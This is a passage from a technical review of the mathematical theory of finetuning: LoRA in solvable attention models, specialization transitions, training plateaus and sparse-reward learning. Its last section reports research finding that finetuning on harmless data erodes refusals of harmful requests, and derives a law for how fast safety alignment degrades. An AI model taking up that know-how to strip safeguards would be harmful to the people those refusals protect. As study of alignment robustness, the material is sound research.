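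Δ/2 + Q0 − M²/Q.

In the example, g is 0.6 and the effective noise falls by 24%, from 1.35 to 1.03. When examples are plentiful, this reduces the number needed by about the same proportion. The test error after a perfect update falls from 2.03 to 1.55. After this rescaling, having a base model can't be worse than having none, because M²/Q is never negative.

A developer can't measure M because it depends on the unknown teacher, but can tune g on the finetuning task without repeating the pretraining. The benefit of tuning depends on how good the pretraining was. If Ŝ is the best possible estimate of S* from the pretraining data, M equals Q and the best factor is 1.

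With softmax, the effective noise no longer summarizes pretraining exactly, but the test error still rose with it in the simulations. Rescaling still helped, and the best factor was about 0.8 times M/Q. El Firdoussi, Chayti and colleagues (2025) also proposed rescaling the frozen base weights, based on a high-dimensional theory of binary classification. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives a similar single-number adjustment to attention for models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

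### When memorizing the pretraining data helps

Duranthon and colleagues also consider finetuning on sequences from the pretraining set instead of new ones, with new labels that reflect the change w*. They find that a badly overfitted base model can then lead to the best recovery of w*.

The base model's scores on its own training sequences are closer to the teacher's than its scores on new ones. With the linear rule, the frozen score on a training sequence is a weighted average of the pretraining label and the score the layer would have given without that sequence in the training set. This shrinks the gap between the frozen score and the label by a factor of 1 + 4V/T², where V is another order parameter that measures how flat the pretraining loss is around its minimum. The effective noise during finetuning is therefore smaller by the square of that factor. With T = 2 and V = 1, the noise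 is a quarter of its value on new sequences.

As the base model gets closer to memorizing the data, V grows and the effective noise on reused sequences approaches zero. The old part of each label then cancels, leaving only the contribution of w*. Complete memorization requires a weak penalty and not too many pretraining sequences. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest number of sequences, as a multiple of D², whose labels the layer can fit exactly.

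However, the test error is measured on new sequences, where the memorized scores are wrong. In a softmax example with N = 0.2D² and n = 3D, the overlap with w* was highest as the pretraining penalty approached zero, but the test error was lowest at a penalty of about 0.3 for both the base and finetuned models. Memorization improved the update, but not enough to make up for the worse base model.

The size of this effect depends on the assumption that the old and new labels of a reused sequence have the same random noise, so a memorized label cancels the noise too. If the noise were drawn again, as it might be when a different person labels the data, complete memorization would leave an effective noise of Δ. In the earlier example, Δ is 0.5, which is still well below 1.35 but not zero.

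### What a test score measures

The mismatch makes it risky to compare finetuned models with different base models. Suppose that, with the linear rule and T = 2, model A has an effective noise of 1.0 on new sequences and an update with an overlap of 0.8. Model B has memorized its pretraining data, so its effective noise on new sequences is 1.8, but its update has an overlap of 0.98. If both updates have the best length for their direction, A's test error is 2.39 and B's is 2.82, even though B's update is much closer to the intended change.

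Model A is the better choice for deployment without further changes. But B's update is more useful for finding out what the model learned from finetuning, or for reusing the learned direction elsewhere.

In the linear case, judging each update by how much it lowers the untuned model's test error corrects the ranking. The reduction is (1 + 1/T)·(2m² − q²), which doesn't contain the effective noise, and it equals 0.61 for A and 1.38 for B. For a given base model, the final score also ranks the updates correctly if each has the best length. An update that points in a good direction but is too long can still score badly.

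Earlier work had found similar mismatches in models that train without labels. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) studied networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. The data contained two hidden directions, one of which did not affect the correlations between input coordinates. Linear networks had lower reconstruction error on new data but missed that direction, while nonlinear networks found both.

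An image generator can become more dependent on its training data even as its test loss falls. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 1,024 face photographs and generated images from the same random noise. The two networks' images were most alike well before the test loss reached its minimum. Each network's images then drifted toward its own training set as the loss kept falling. In the LoRA model, by contrast, memorization raises the test error. So test scores can mislead in either direction, and what they fail to measure depends on the task.

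### Choosing which examples to label

Labels for finetuning are often expensive, so the choice of which examples to label matters. Duranthon and colleagues propose running the base model on a large pool of unlabelled sequences and labelling those whose frozen scores are closest to zero, where attention is spread almost evenly over the tokens.

The rule works because the base model's scores partly predict its errors. Given a frozen score z, the teacher's old score has mean (M/Q)·z and variance Δ/2 + Q0 − M²/Q. If z is close to zero in every selected sequence, only this variance is left. Selection therefore lowers the effective noise during finetuning to the same value as the best rescaling, which is 1.03 in the example. With the linear rule, combining selection with rescaling does not lower the noise further, because rescaling already removes the part of the error that z predicts. Selection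 also does not correct the frozen scores on test inputs, so only rescaling lowers the test error that remains after a perfect update.

In simulations with softmax and a pool of 100D sequences, the selection improved the test error and the overlap with w* at every noise level. It helped most when the effective noise was high and the budget covered only a small part of the pool. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier high-dimensional theories for assuming that the model choosing the examples is perfect or has separate training data that doesn't count toward the budget. The LoRA model makes the second assumption, but this is reasonable for finetuning because a pretrained base model is already available.

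Choosing such similar examples works here because the frozen scores are independent of w* in the high-dimensional limit, so the selected sequences still vary as much as any others along the new direction. It may be bad advice for real data. Duranthon and colleagues note that data with several distinct clusters would require a different rule.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, recommend covering many directions instead. They worry that training could get stuck at a solution that no small change improves but that isn't the best one. They use a number δ between 0 and 1 to measure how unevenly the data constrain possible low-rank updates. They prove that there are no such solutions if the LoRA rank is above r*·(2δ/(1 − δ))², where r* is the rank of the best update. At δ = 1/2, the guarantee requires a LoRA rank more than four times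 r*. A rank-one correction has the guarantee only if δ is below 1/3.

They tested the advice on MPNet, a small language model, by finetuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For a fixed number of examples, spreading them evenly over groups with different gradients gave better accuracy than drawing most from a few groups. The advantage shrank at higher ranks. Examples on which the model was already very confident were the least useful.

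The two recommendations address different problems, and a developer could try to follow both by varying the inputs in ways that keep the frozen scores similar. In a real network, it may be hard to vary the inputs without also changing those scores.

### Simulations and limits

The theory matched simulations of the complete two-stage procedure at D = 150 and simulations with reused sequences at D = 1,000. The derivation combines the replica method with related techniques and relies on stability conditions that Duranthon and colleagues checked numerically, so it isn't a full proof. For the pretraining stage, it uses results from Boncoraglio and colleagues, who likewise present their main formula as a claim rather than a proof, though it agreed closely with networks they trained at D = 100.

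The formulas describe the best solution to each training problem, which an optimizer may not find. The optimizer found it in most simulations, and the researchers repeated the few runs that failed. But for randomly chosen examples with high effective noise and a weak finetuning penalty, most runs failed, so the researchers started them at w*. The theory also leaves out training time. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) shows that stronger pretraining can slow LoRA down even when the tasks match.

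The layer has one attention head, whereas language models have many per layer, each with its own scores. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found that the heads in a solvable multi-head model learn different directions one after another. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies how much data this requires. With several heads, one effective noise might not be enough, because each head could have its own errors and more than one head could learn part of w*.

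A rank-one update may be more realistic for alignment than it sounds. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a few directions often govern safety-related behaviour in language models. But full finetuning for safety changed the weights in many directions, so the solvable model may not describe it. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA added prominent new directions to the weights, which they call intruder dimensions, while full finetuning did not. The solvable model has an extreme version of this, because the strength of the learned direction grows like D while that of the strongest pretrained direction grows only like √D.

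The most important restriction for alignment is that pretraining, finetuning and test sequences all come from the same Gaussian distribution, and both tasks share S* exactly. The effective noise therefore measures the base model's errors on familiar inputs. In this model, an update with a high overlap with w* is right for every input, but only because the teacher applies the same w* to all of them.

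## When does generalization appear suddenly during finetuning?

The static LoRA theory leaves out training time, which matters here because a student can improve suddenly in two ways. If a researcher trains many students to completion on datasets of different sizes, the final error may drop sharply at a certain size. Or a single student may make almost no progress for a long time and then improve quickly. The two are easy to confuse, especially in one-pass training, where each step uses one new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

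### Hidden units that lock onto teacher features

The specialization transition is a sudden change that occurs as the amount of training data increases. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher with one layer of K hidden units and a student of the same design. In its main examples, both networks add up the outputs of their hidden units with equal weights, so swapping two units doesn't change a network's output. K is large but much smaller than the input dimension d. The relevant measure of data is n/(dK), the number of training examples per trainable weight.

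With few examples, every student unit has the same slight overlap with every teacher unit, so the student has learned what the teacher's units have in common but not what each one does. Past a threshold number of examples, each student unit lines up with one particular teacher unit and the error falls. The order parameter is a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit minus its overlap with the others. It is zero below the threshold and positive above it.

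The threshold exists because specialized students fit the data better than unspecialized ones but are far rarer, since each unit has to point in nearly the right direction. Every new example adds to their advantage in fit. Once this advantage outweighs their rarity, they dominate the total score that the replica method calculates.

Whether the transition is continuous or sudden depends on each hidden unit's nonlinear function and on how much randomness training leaves in the weights. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the order parameter rises continuously from zero if the randomness is moderate but jumps if training minimizes the loss almost exactly. With the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, it jumps in both cases.

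When there is a jump, specialized and unspecialized solutions coexist over a range of dataset sizes. The specialized solution first appears at a size called the spinodal point but becomes dominant only at the transition. Within this range, the starting weights can determine which solution training finds. In simulations with d = 500 and K = 10, noisy gradient descent that started near the teacher stayed with the specialized solution at dataset sizes from the spinodal point upward. It reached that solution from random weights only beyond the transition. Ordinary gradient descent from random weights needed about 2.3 examples per weight with ReLU and 2.5 with the error function, although one noiseless example per weight is enough in principle.

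The transition depends on the data and the training objective, so pretraining doesn't move it. Pretraining can reduce the data needed to reach the specialized solution, at best to the spinodal point. Below the transition, some runs that started near the teacher had a lower error than any method could achieve from the data alone. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the starting weights and to runs too short to erase their influence. This lasting influence complicates tests of a theory of fully trained networks, but finetuning relies on it.

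Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights changes the objective, so it could shift the transition or remove it. In a magnet, an external field smooths out a continuous transition, while a discontinuous one persists in a weak field but disappears in a strong one. The penalty should act like such a field if the pretrained weights already distinguish the hidden units, though Pérez Ortiz and colleagues did not test this.

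Wider networks have a similar transition. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) let K grow in proportion to d and n in proportion to d². Before the transition, the student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights. At the transition, its overlap with the individual weights jumps. For some teachers, the standard algorithms they tried got stuck or needed training time that seemed to grow exponentially with d. Good starting weights could be especially valuable for those teachers, because more data alone wouldn't make the better solution easy to find.

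### Attention that switches from position to meaning

An attention layer can combine tokens based on their order or their content. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens et al., 2024) uses a teacher that does both. Its attention pattern is a weighted average of one based on content, with weight 1 − ω, and a fixed one based on position, with weight ω. The student has one trainable vector and takes two-token sentences as input, with a position vector added to each token.

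The order parameters are θ, the student's overlap with the teacher's content vector, and m, its overlap with the position vector. Below a critical n/d, the solution with the lowest training loss has m > 0 and θ = 0, so the student relies on position. Above it, θ > 0 and m = 0. Both jump at the critical n/d because the training loss has two separate minima, and the lower one changes from positional to semantic. The critical n/d rises with ω because a more positional teacher gives the student less evidence about content.

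The test error drops noticeably when the attention layer switches from using positions to using content. In the positional phase of the main example, the attention layer did worse than a simple linear layer that can use only positions. In every setting tested, it overtook the linear layer only at or after the switch.

The theory locates the minima but doesn't predict which one training will reach. Cui and colleagues reached one by starting gradient descent at the position vector and the other by starting at the teacher's content vector. From random weights, gradient descent could reach either minimum or get stuck in a different one. Starting from pretrained weights therefore leaves the critical n/d unchanged, but it can keep the student near one minimum after the other has become lower. A base model that relies on word order could continue to do so even when the finetuning data favour a solution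 based on meaning.

### The search phase in one-pass training

Even if there is enough data, training may take a long time to pick up the teacher's direction. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analyse one-pass training when the expected loss depends only on the overlap m between student and teacher. Near m = 0, this loss is approximately

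constant − c·m^k*,

where c is positive and k* is a whole number called the information exponent. The push toward the teacher is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to m^(k*−1). A random start has an overlap of only about 1/√d. If k* is 1, the push is already strong. If k* is 2, it grows in proportion to the overlap, so the overlap increases exponentially. If k* is 3 or more, there is almost no push at the start.

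A rough calculation shows how many examples this search takes when k* is at least 3. With a step size of s/d, each example adds about (s/d)·m^(k*−1) to the overlap. It also adds random movement in the other d − 1 directions, which costs about (s²/d)·m once the student's weights are rescaled to length one. The gain exceeds the cost only if s is below about m^(k*−2). At that step size, the number of examples needed to double the overlap is roughly

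d / m^(2k*−4).

Substituting m = 1/√d gives d^(k*−1). Ben Arous and colleagues prove this scaling up to logarithmic factors. The search needs on the order of d examples for k* = 1 and about d·log d for k* = 2. Once the student has a clear overlap with the teacher, the remaining descent takes only about d more examples. So for k* of 2 or more, the search uses nearly all the examples, and the learning curve looks flat for a long time before performance improves rapidly.

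The same formula shows why pretraining helps. This table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses d = 1,000.

| Initial overlap | Examples for k* = 3 | Examples for k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (random) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.3 | 11,000 | 120,000 |

Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models*, prove that pretraining can reduce the number of examples needed by a power of d. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend the argument to labels from a weaker model. When k* is at least 3 and n is proportional to d, training from a random start fails even with correct labels, but training from a pretrained start can succeed with the weaker labels if the start is close enough to the teacher.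 For three common types of nonlinearity, the proof requires a start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the teacher (an overlap of at least 0.994), so it covers only students that have almost nothing left to learn. In simulations, starts up to about 50 degrees away (an overlap of 0.64) also worked, so the effect seems to extend well beyond what is proved.

How much the plateau matters depends on the task and the algorithm. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists an information exponent of 1 for linear and ReLU teachers and 2 for the square and the absolute value. An exponent of k comes from less familiar functions such as the k-th Hermite polynomial, which is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. Nwemadji and colleagues note that training that reuses examples can often succeed with only about d of them. A developer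 who makes several passes over the finetuning data may therefore see a much shorter plateau than the one-pass theory predicts.

### Why a better base model can slow LoRA down

Nwemadji and colleagues show that a better base model can lengthen a plateau when finetuning with LoRA, although the results above suggest it would shorten every plateau. In their model, the frozen weights are μ·w*, with μ between 0 and 1, so they point in the right direction but are too short. The LoRA update is u·ω, where u is a trainable number and ω is a trainable direction of length one. The order parameters are u and the overlap m between ω and w*. Both start at about 1/√d, which is close to the usual practice of starting the update at zero.

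The mechanism is clearest when student and teacher are linear. Half the squared error is then

½·[(1 − μ)² − 2(1 − μ)·u·m + u²],

and while u and m are small, gradient descent with a small learning rate follows

du/dt = (1 − μ)·m − u and dm/dt = (1 − μ)·u.

Neither quantity can grow without the other, and the coupling between them is 1 − μ, the part of the task that pretraining left unfinished. The −u term also pulls the update's size toward zero. The two quantities grow exponentially at the rate (√(1 + 4(1 − μ)²) − 1)/2, which is 0.21 for μ = 0.5 but only 0.0099 for μ = 0.9. At d = 1,000, growing from 1/√d to order one takes about 17 units of time for μ = 0.5 and about 350 for μ = 0.9.

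The stronger base model still starts with a large advantage: its error on the plateau is (1 − μ)² = 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the weaker one. But the weaker model starts improving much sooner and has the lower error for most of the stronger model's plateau. The slowdown comes from building the correction as a product of two small factors. If all the weights were trainable, the gradient would act directly on the remaining gap, which would shrink at the same relative rate for any μ.

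This slowdown depends on several conditions:

- With linear, error-function and sigmoid units, a larger μ always lengthens the search. With ReLU it shortens the search slightly until μ reaches about 0.2, then lengthens it.
- When the units compute an odd Hermite polynomial of degree 3 or higher, there is at least one value of μ at which the coupling vanishes and the usual escape fails. For degree 3, this value is close to 0.325.
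- Training on squared labels during the search reverses the pattern for linear and error-function teachers, so a larger μ speeds up the escape. It also removes the sticking points for odd polynomials. Training then returns to the original labels to finish the task.

In this simplified version, multiplying the frozen weights by 1/μ would solve the task without any search. Nwemadji and colleagues also study misaligned frozen weights, where rescaling alone would not be enough.

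They tested the prediction with small vision transformers, which apply attention to pieces of an image. They pretrained the networks on one image task, saved checkpoints at several points, and then trained LoRA updates on another task. With handwritten letters as the source task and clothing images as the target, the checkpoint from epoch 5 reached 80.2% accuracy after 100 epochs of LoRA. The checkpoint from epoch 100 reached only 77.5%, although it was more accurate on the letters. The checkpoint from epoch 2 reached 79.0%, so pretraining from epoch 2 to epoch 5 did help.

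These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they don't show that its mechanism is the cause. If the gap between checkpoints came from a delay, it should shrink with longer finetuning, yet the gap between the epoch-5 and epoch-100 checkpoints was 2.7 points after 20 epochs of LoRA and 2.8 after 100. In the other transfer task, from photographs to house numbers, the gap between the earliest and latest checkpoints grew from 3.4 to 4.7 points. The later checkpoints might have features that suit the new task less well, which the theory rules out by using matched tasks.

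### Learning when only complete success earns a reward

Finetuning on a reward has a different cause of delay. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, use the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, which the student earns only if all T decisions in an episode are right. Each decision is the sign of w·x. After each episode, the student's weights change by

η/(T√d) · G · Σ yₜ·xₜ,

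where η is the learning rate, xₜ is the input at decision t, and yₜ is the student's own answer, +1 or −1. G is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. A rewarded student thus becomes more likely to repeat what it just did, but it never sees the correct answers to a failed episode.

The order parameters are R = w·w*/d and Q = w·w/d, where the teacher's weights satisfy w*·w* = d. The overlap is ρ = R/√Q, and P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π is again the chance that a single decision is right. With time α measured in episodes divided by d, the equations in the high-dimensional limit are

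dR/dα = η·(1 + ρ)·P^(T−1)/√(2π),

dQ/dα = η·√(2Q/π)·(1 + ρ)·P^(T−1) + η²·P^T/T.

Combining them gives the rate of change of the overlap:

dρ/dα = η·(1 − ρ²)·P^(T−1)/√(2πQ) − η²·ρ·P^T/(2QT).

The first term is the pull toward the teacher, and the second is noise from the random inputs. P is one half at a random start, so each extra decision in the episode halves the initial pull. As the student improves, successes become more common and learning speeds up, so a long plateau is followed by a rapid rise. For T = 12, the pull at an overlap of 0.5 is about 18 times as strong as at zero, so a pretrained student can skip most of the plateau.

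A penalty for failure also shortens the plateau, because the student learns from every episode. If G is −p after a failure, the pull increases by a factor of 1 + p. But the noise also increases, because P^T in the second term becomes P^T + p²·(1 − P^T). Nearly every episode fails early in training, so this extra noise can cancel the pull before the student has learned much.

With T = 13, η = 1 and the student's length fixed so that Q = 1, solving the equation for p = 0.2 gives a final overlap of 0.96 from any start. For p = 0.3, a student that starts at random gets stuck at an overlap of about 0.055, while one that starts above 0.33 still reaches 0.96. Patel and colleagues call the region where the outcome depends on the starting overlap "hybrid-hard" and describe the change as a first-order phase transition, meaning one with a jump. Learning slows down sharply just before the transition.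 The region shrinks as episodes get shorter and eventually disappears.

Rewarding the student for n or more correct decisions out of 13, rather than only for all 13, speeds up early learning but lowers final accuracy. A random student meets a threshold of 10 in 4.6% of episodes, compared with 0.012% for all 13. However, the update then also reinforces up to three wrong decisions, which lowers the final overlap. Lengthening the episodes as the student improves avoids part of this trade-off, and Patel and colleagues derive the best schedule for doing so.

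The same trade-off appeared in a simplified video game in which the player has to dodge projectiles for a fixed time. Agents trained with four lives improved faster at first, but agents trained with one life eventually did better in one-life tests. The trade-off also appeared in a version of Pong with a deeper network. In the solvable model, the student's decisions don't affect its next inputs, whereas each word a language model writes changes the context for later words.

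### Rewards that barely vary across answers

Reward training can stall even when the model can compute its expected reward exactly. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers to that prompt. The constant depends on the network and the answer length. If nearly all of the model's answers are equally bad, the gradient is tiny even if much better answers exist.

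A language model turns scores into probabilities with softmax, so the gradient of the expected reward with respect to one answer's score is that answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Likely answers contribute little to the gradient because their rewards are close to the average, and the rare good answer contributes little because its probability is small.

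Suppose a model has only two possible answers, a good one with probability p and reward 1, and a bad one with reward −1, and training adjusts the log-odds of the good answer. Under gradient ascent on the expected reward, p changes at the rate 2p²(1 − p)². Training on the good answer as a labelled example instead gives the rate p(1 − p)². Starting from p = 0.001, p reaches one half after about 506 units of time with the reward and about 8 with the labelled example. Starting from one in a million, the times are about 500,000 and 15. This matches a general result that Razin and colleagues prove for linear models, in which the time is at least of order 1/(standard deviation)² with a reward but only of order log(1/standard deviation) with labels.

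They looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts got poor answers whose rewards barely varied. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, reward training alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Finetuning on labelled examples before reward training raised this to 0.54. Larger learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not help.

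The labelled phase can be small. On one of the datasets, 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual training steps were enough to reach 96% of the reward that followed a full labelled phase. A few examples can make good answers likely enough for the reward to distinguish them from bad ones, which is similar to raising the initial overlap in the RL perceptron.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can make training arbitrarily slow if its scores have low variance, meaning that it scores likely answers nearly equally. The same reward model can also work well for one language model and poorly for another, because the two produce different answers. As the variance falls, the paper's general lower bound on training time grows only as the variance to the power −1/3, much more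 slowly than in the simple linear case. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the connection between low variance and slow training.

### Which of these changes are phase transitions?

| Change | Quantity that varies | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Specialization of hidden units | Examples per weight | Phase transition, continuous or with a jump |
| Attention from position to meaning | n/d | Phase transition with a jump |
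| Trapping by a penalty in the RL perceptron | Size of the penalty | Phase transition with a jump |
| End of the search phase from a random start, k* ≥ 2 | Number of examples seen | Jump only on a time scale that grows with d |
| End of the LoRA plateau | Training time | Jump only on a time scale that grows with log d |
| Rise after sparse rewards | Training time | Crossover |
| Rise after nearly equal rewards | Training time | Crossover |

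The search phase is a borderline case. From a random start with k* of 2 or more, the plateau grows faster with d than the descent that follows. Rescaling time so that the plateau always has length one therefore turns the improvement into a step in the high-dimensional limit. The step occurs when training finds the teacher, and does not reflect a change in the best solution for the data. If pretraining supplies an overlap that stays fixed as d grows, the improvement becomes a crossover.

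For LoRA and for k* = 2, even the step from a small start would be hard to see in practice, because the plateau is only about log d times as long as the rise. That factor is 7 for a thousand dimensions and 14 for a million. The RL perceptron's plateau gets longer with the number of decisions and doesn't sharpen with d, because the initial pull toward the teacher is weak but not zero.

Training longer on the same data helps distinguish a plateau from a shortage of data, because it can end a plateau but can't make up for having too little data to reach a specialization threshold. If runs started from two different checkpoints have settled at clearly different errors on the same data, two solutions may coexist, as they do near a discontinuous transition.

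## Why does finetuning change behaviour on inputs it never saw?

The models discussed so far test the student on the same kind of inputs it trained on. Alignment finetuning also has to work off-distribution, on inputs unlike those in the finetuning data. A developer may want lessons from medical questions to carry over to legal ones, and may also want a model finetuned on recipes to keep refusing dangerous requests. Both depend on how much the network's internal representations of the finetuning inputs overlap with those of the new ones.

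### A network with three weights

Gradient descent changes the weights of the one-layer linear student only within the span of the finetuning inputs. The student's output on any input orthogonal to all of them therefore keeps its pretrained value, however long finetuning lasts.

A second layer removes this protection. Suppose the output is v·(b1·x1 + b2·x2), where b1 and b2 turn the input into a single feature and all inputs share the readout v. All three weights start at 1, so the output is 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training uses only the input (1, 0), with a target of 4.

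The output on the trained input is v·b1, and the output on the untrained input is v·b2. Because x2 is zero in the training example, b2 has no gradient and stays at 1. The output on the untrained input therefore always equals v.

| Weights trained | Final v | Final b1 | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only v | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Only b1 and b2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

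To derive the middle row, let r = 4 − v·b1 be the remaining gap. Gradient descent with small steps follows

dv/dt = r·b1 and db1/dt = r·v.

Both v² and b1² then grow at the rate 2·r·v·b1, so v² − b1² stays constant. Because it starts at zero, v and b1 remain equal, and they reach the target when both are 2.

How much the untrained output changes also depends on the initial split between the layers. If v starts at 2 and the other weights at 0.5, both outputs again start at 1, and full training raises the untrained output to only 1.25. If v starts at 0.5 and the others at 2, both outputs still start at 1, but the untrained output rises to 3.19. The diagonal networks of Anguita and colleagues depend on this split in a similar way.

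All these networks fit the training data perfectly, and the data don't determine which answer on (0, 1) is right. Suppose the output is the strength of a refusal and (1, 0) is a dangerous request in English. If (0, 1) is the same request in Welsh, the right output is 4, and training only v generalizes perfectly. If (0, 1) is a harmless question, the output should stay at 1, and training only v wrongly raises it to 4. Full finetuning gives 2, which is too weak for the dangerous request and too strong for the harmless one.

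In any network, a small training step on input x changes the output on another input u in proportion to the inner product of the two inputs' gradients. An input's gradient lists how much the output on that input responds to each weight. In the example, the trained input's gradient initially has an inner product of 2 with itself and 1 with the untrained input's gradient, so the untrained output starts out moving half as fast as the trained one. A language model uses most of the same weights for different prompts, so an inner product of exactly zero would be unusual.

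### Feature distortion

The three-weight network also illustrates a theory from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They assume that pretraining has produced good features, meaning that a suitable readout could use them to compute the right answer on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The readout is new and starts at zero or at random values, as is usual when a pretrained network gets a new classification task.

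Suppose the correct rule is 4·x1 + 4·x2. The pretrained feature x1 + x2 is then perfect, and the network only needs v = 4. Full finetuning also doubles b1, so it stops at v = 2. But b2 hasn't changed, so the network gives the untrained input x2 a weight of 2 instead of 4. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

If the features are perfect and the readout starts at zero or at random, full finetuning provably has some off-distribution error throughout training, so early stopping can't remove it. Training only the readout gives no such error in this case. When the features are imperfect, full finetuning does better than readout-only training on familiar inputs because it can adjust the features to fit the training data.

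The proposed remedy is to train the readout first and then all the weights. In the example, v reaches 4 in the first stage, which leaves no gap for the second stage to close. The proof that this works covers only perfect features, where the second stage changes nothing, so only experiments support using it in practice.

Kumar and colleagues finetuned pretrained image networks and tested them on ten datasets that differed from the training images. For example, they finetuned one network on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracies.

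| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Readout first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the readout beat full finetuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions were test sets designed to closely resemble the training data. Even when the researchers used the shifted images to decide when to stop training, full finetuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the readout.

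The feature measurements fit the theory less well. In one animal dataset, full finetuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The theory predicts no movement outside the span of the training data, so it leaves out most of the change in the real network. Training the readout first did reduce both movements, to about 0.001.

Language models normally keep their pretrained readout, so they avoid the problem that a random readout causes here. Later evidence suggests that their refusals can fail in a different way. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) finetuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 harmless instructions, and the models then answered many harmful requests. Decoding the intermediate layers showed that the refusal signal still grew toward the output, but the compliance signal had become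 stronger.

When the answer was made to start with "I'm sorry", one finetuned Llama model answered 2.1% of harmful requests, down from 59.6%, and another answered 34.9%, down from 85.7%. Finetuning had apparently preserved the features that detect a harmful request but changed how the later layers used them. This is more like a change in v than a distortion of b1 and b2.

Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activity from the aligned model into the finetuned one, which restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal. This is only weak evidence about where in the network the damage occurred, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word. Copying it would restore refusals wherever the damage was.

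### The fourth-power law

In the three-weight network, training changes the output on the untrained input from the first step. Finetuning could also start in a direction that doesn't harm alignment and later turn toward one that does. The 2026 fourth-power law describes how quickly alignment would then deteriorate.

The law relies on the Fisher information matrix, F, which measures how sensitive a model's answers are to its weights. A small weight change δ moves the answers by a KL divergence of about ½·δᵀFδ. *The Geometry of Forgetting* uses the same formula to define which updates are safe. A small step changes the answers most along the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. When F is computed on prompts that test alignment, these eigenvectors span the sensitive subspace.

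The law makes three assumptions:

- Nearly all the sensitivity lies in a few directions, and it is high there.
- The finetuning gradient is at first almost orthogonal to those directions.
- As the weights move, the gradient turns toward those directions. This is curvature coupling.

Two weights are enough to see the consequence. Let a be an ordinary weight and s a sensitive one, both starting at zero. The finetuning loss is −a − κ·a·s, and the loss of alignment is ½·λ·s². Gradient descent on the finetuning loss gives

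da/dt = 1 + κ·s and ds/dt = κ·a.

The gradient does not move s at first. But a grows roughly like t, and this moves s to about κ·t²/2. The alignment loss, ½·λ·s², is then about λ·κ²·t⁴/8. If the gradient had moved s directly at a constant rate c, s would have been c·t and the loss ½·λ·c²·t².

Under the fourth-power law, a run does only 0.4% of its damage in the first quarter and about 6% by the halfway point. A developer who checks occasionally might see no damage and then an apparent collapse, but the damage grows smoothly, so this is a crossover and not a phase transition.

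Safety tests can make the change look even more abrupt. A model that always gives its most likely answer switches from refusing to complying as soon as complying becomes more likely, even if both probabilities are changing gradually. This may be why *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes "safety basins" with step-like edges. The basins show how the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model answers, varies with the distance the weights are moved in a chosen direction. They don't show how KL divergence grows with training time.

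The law doesn't by itself explain why alignment can fail within a few steps. At early times t⁴ is smaller than t², so damage through curvature coupling starts more slowly than damage through direct overlap. It is fast only if λ or κ is large. Even a small initial overlap ε matters, because ε·t exceeds κ·t²/2 until t = 2ε/κ, and the damage grows as t² until about then.

KL divergence also counts any change in the answers, including a politer refusal. The derivation is a short-time expansion, so it doesn't describe the end of a long run. *The Geometry of Forgetting* derives a quadratic law for a series of adaptations, which needn't conflict with a fourth-power law within a single run. If every adaptation moved the weights equally far in the same sensitive direction, the total loss would grow with the square of the number of adaptations.

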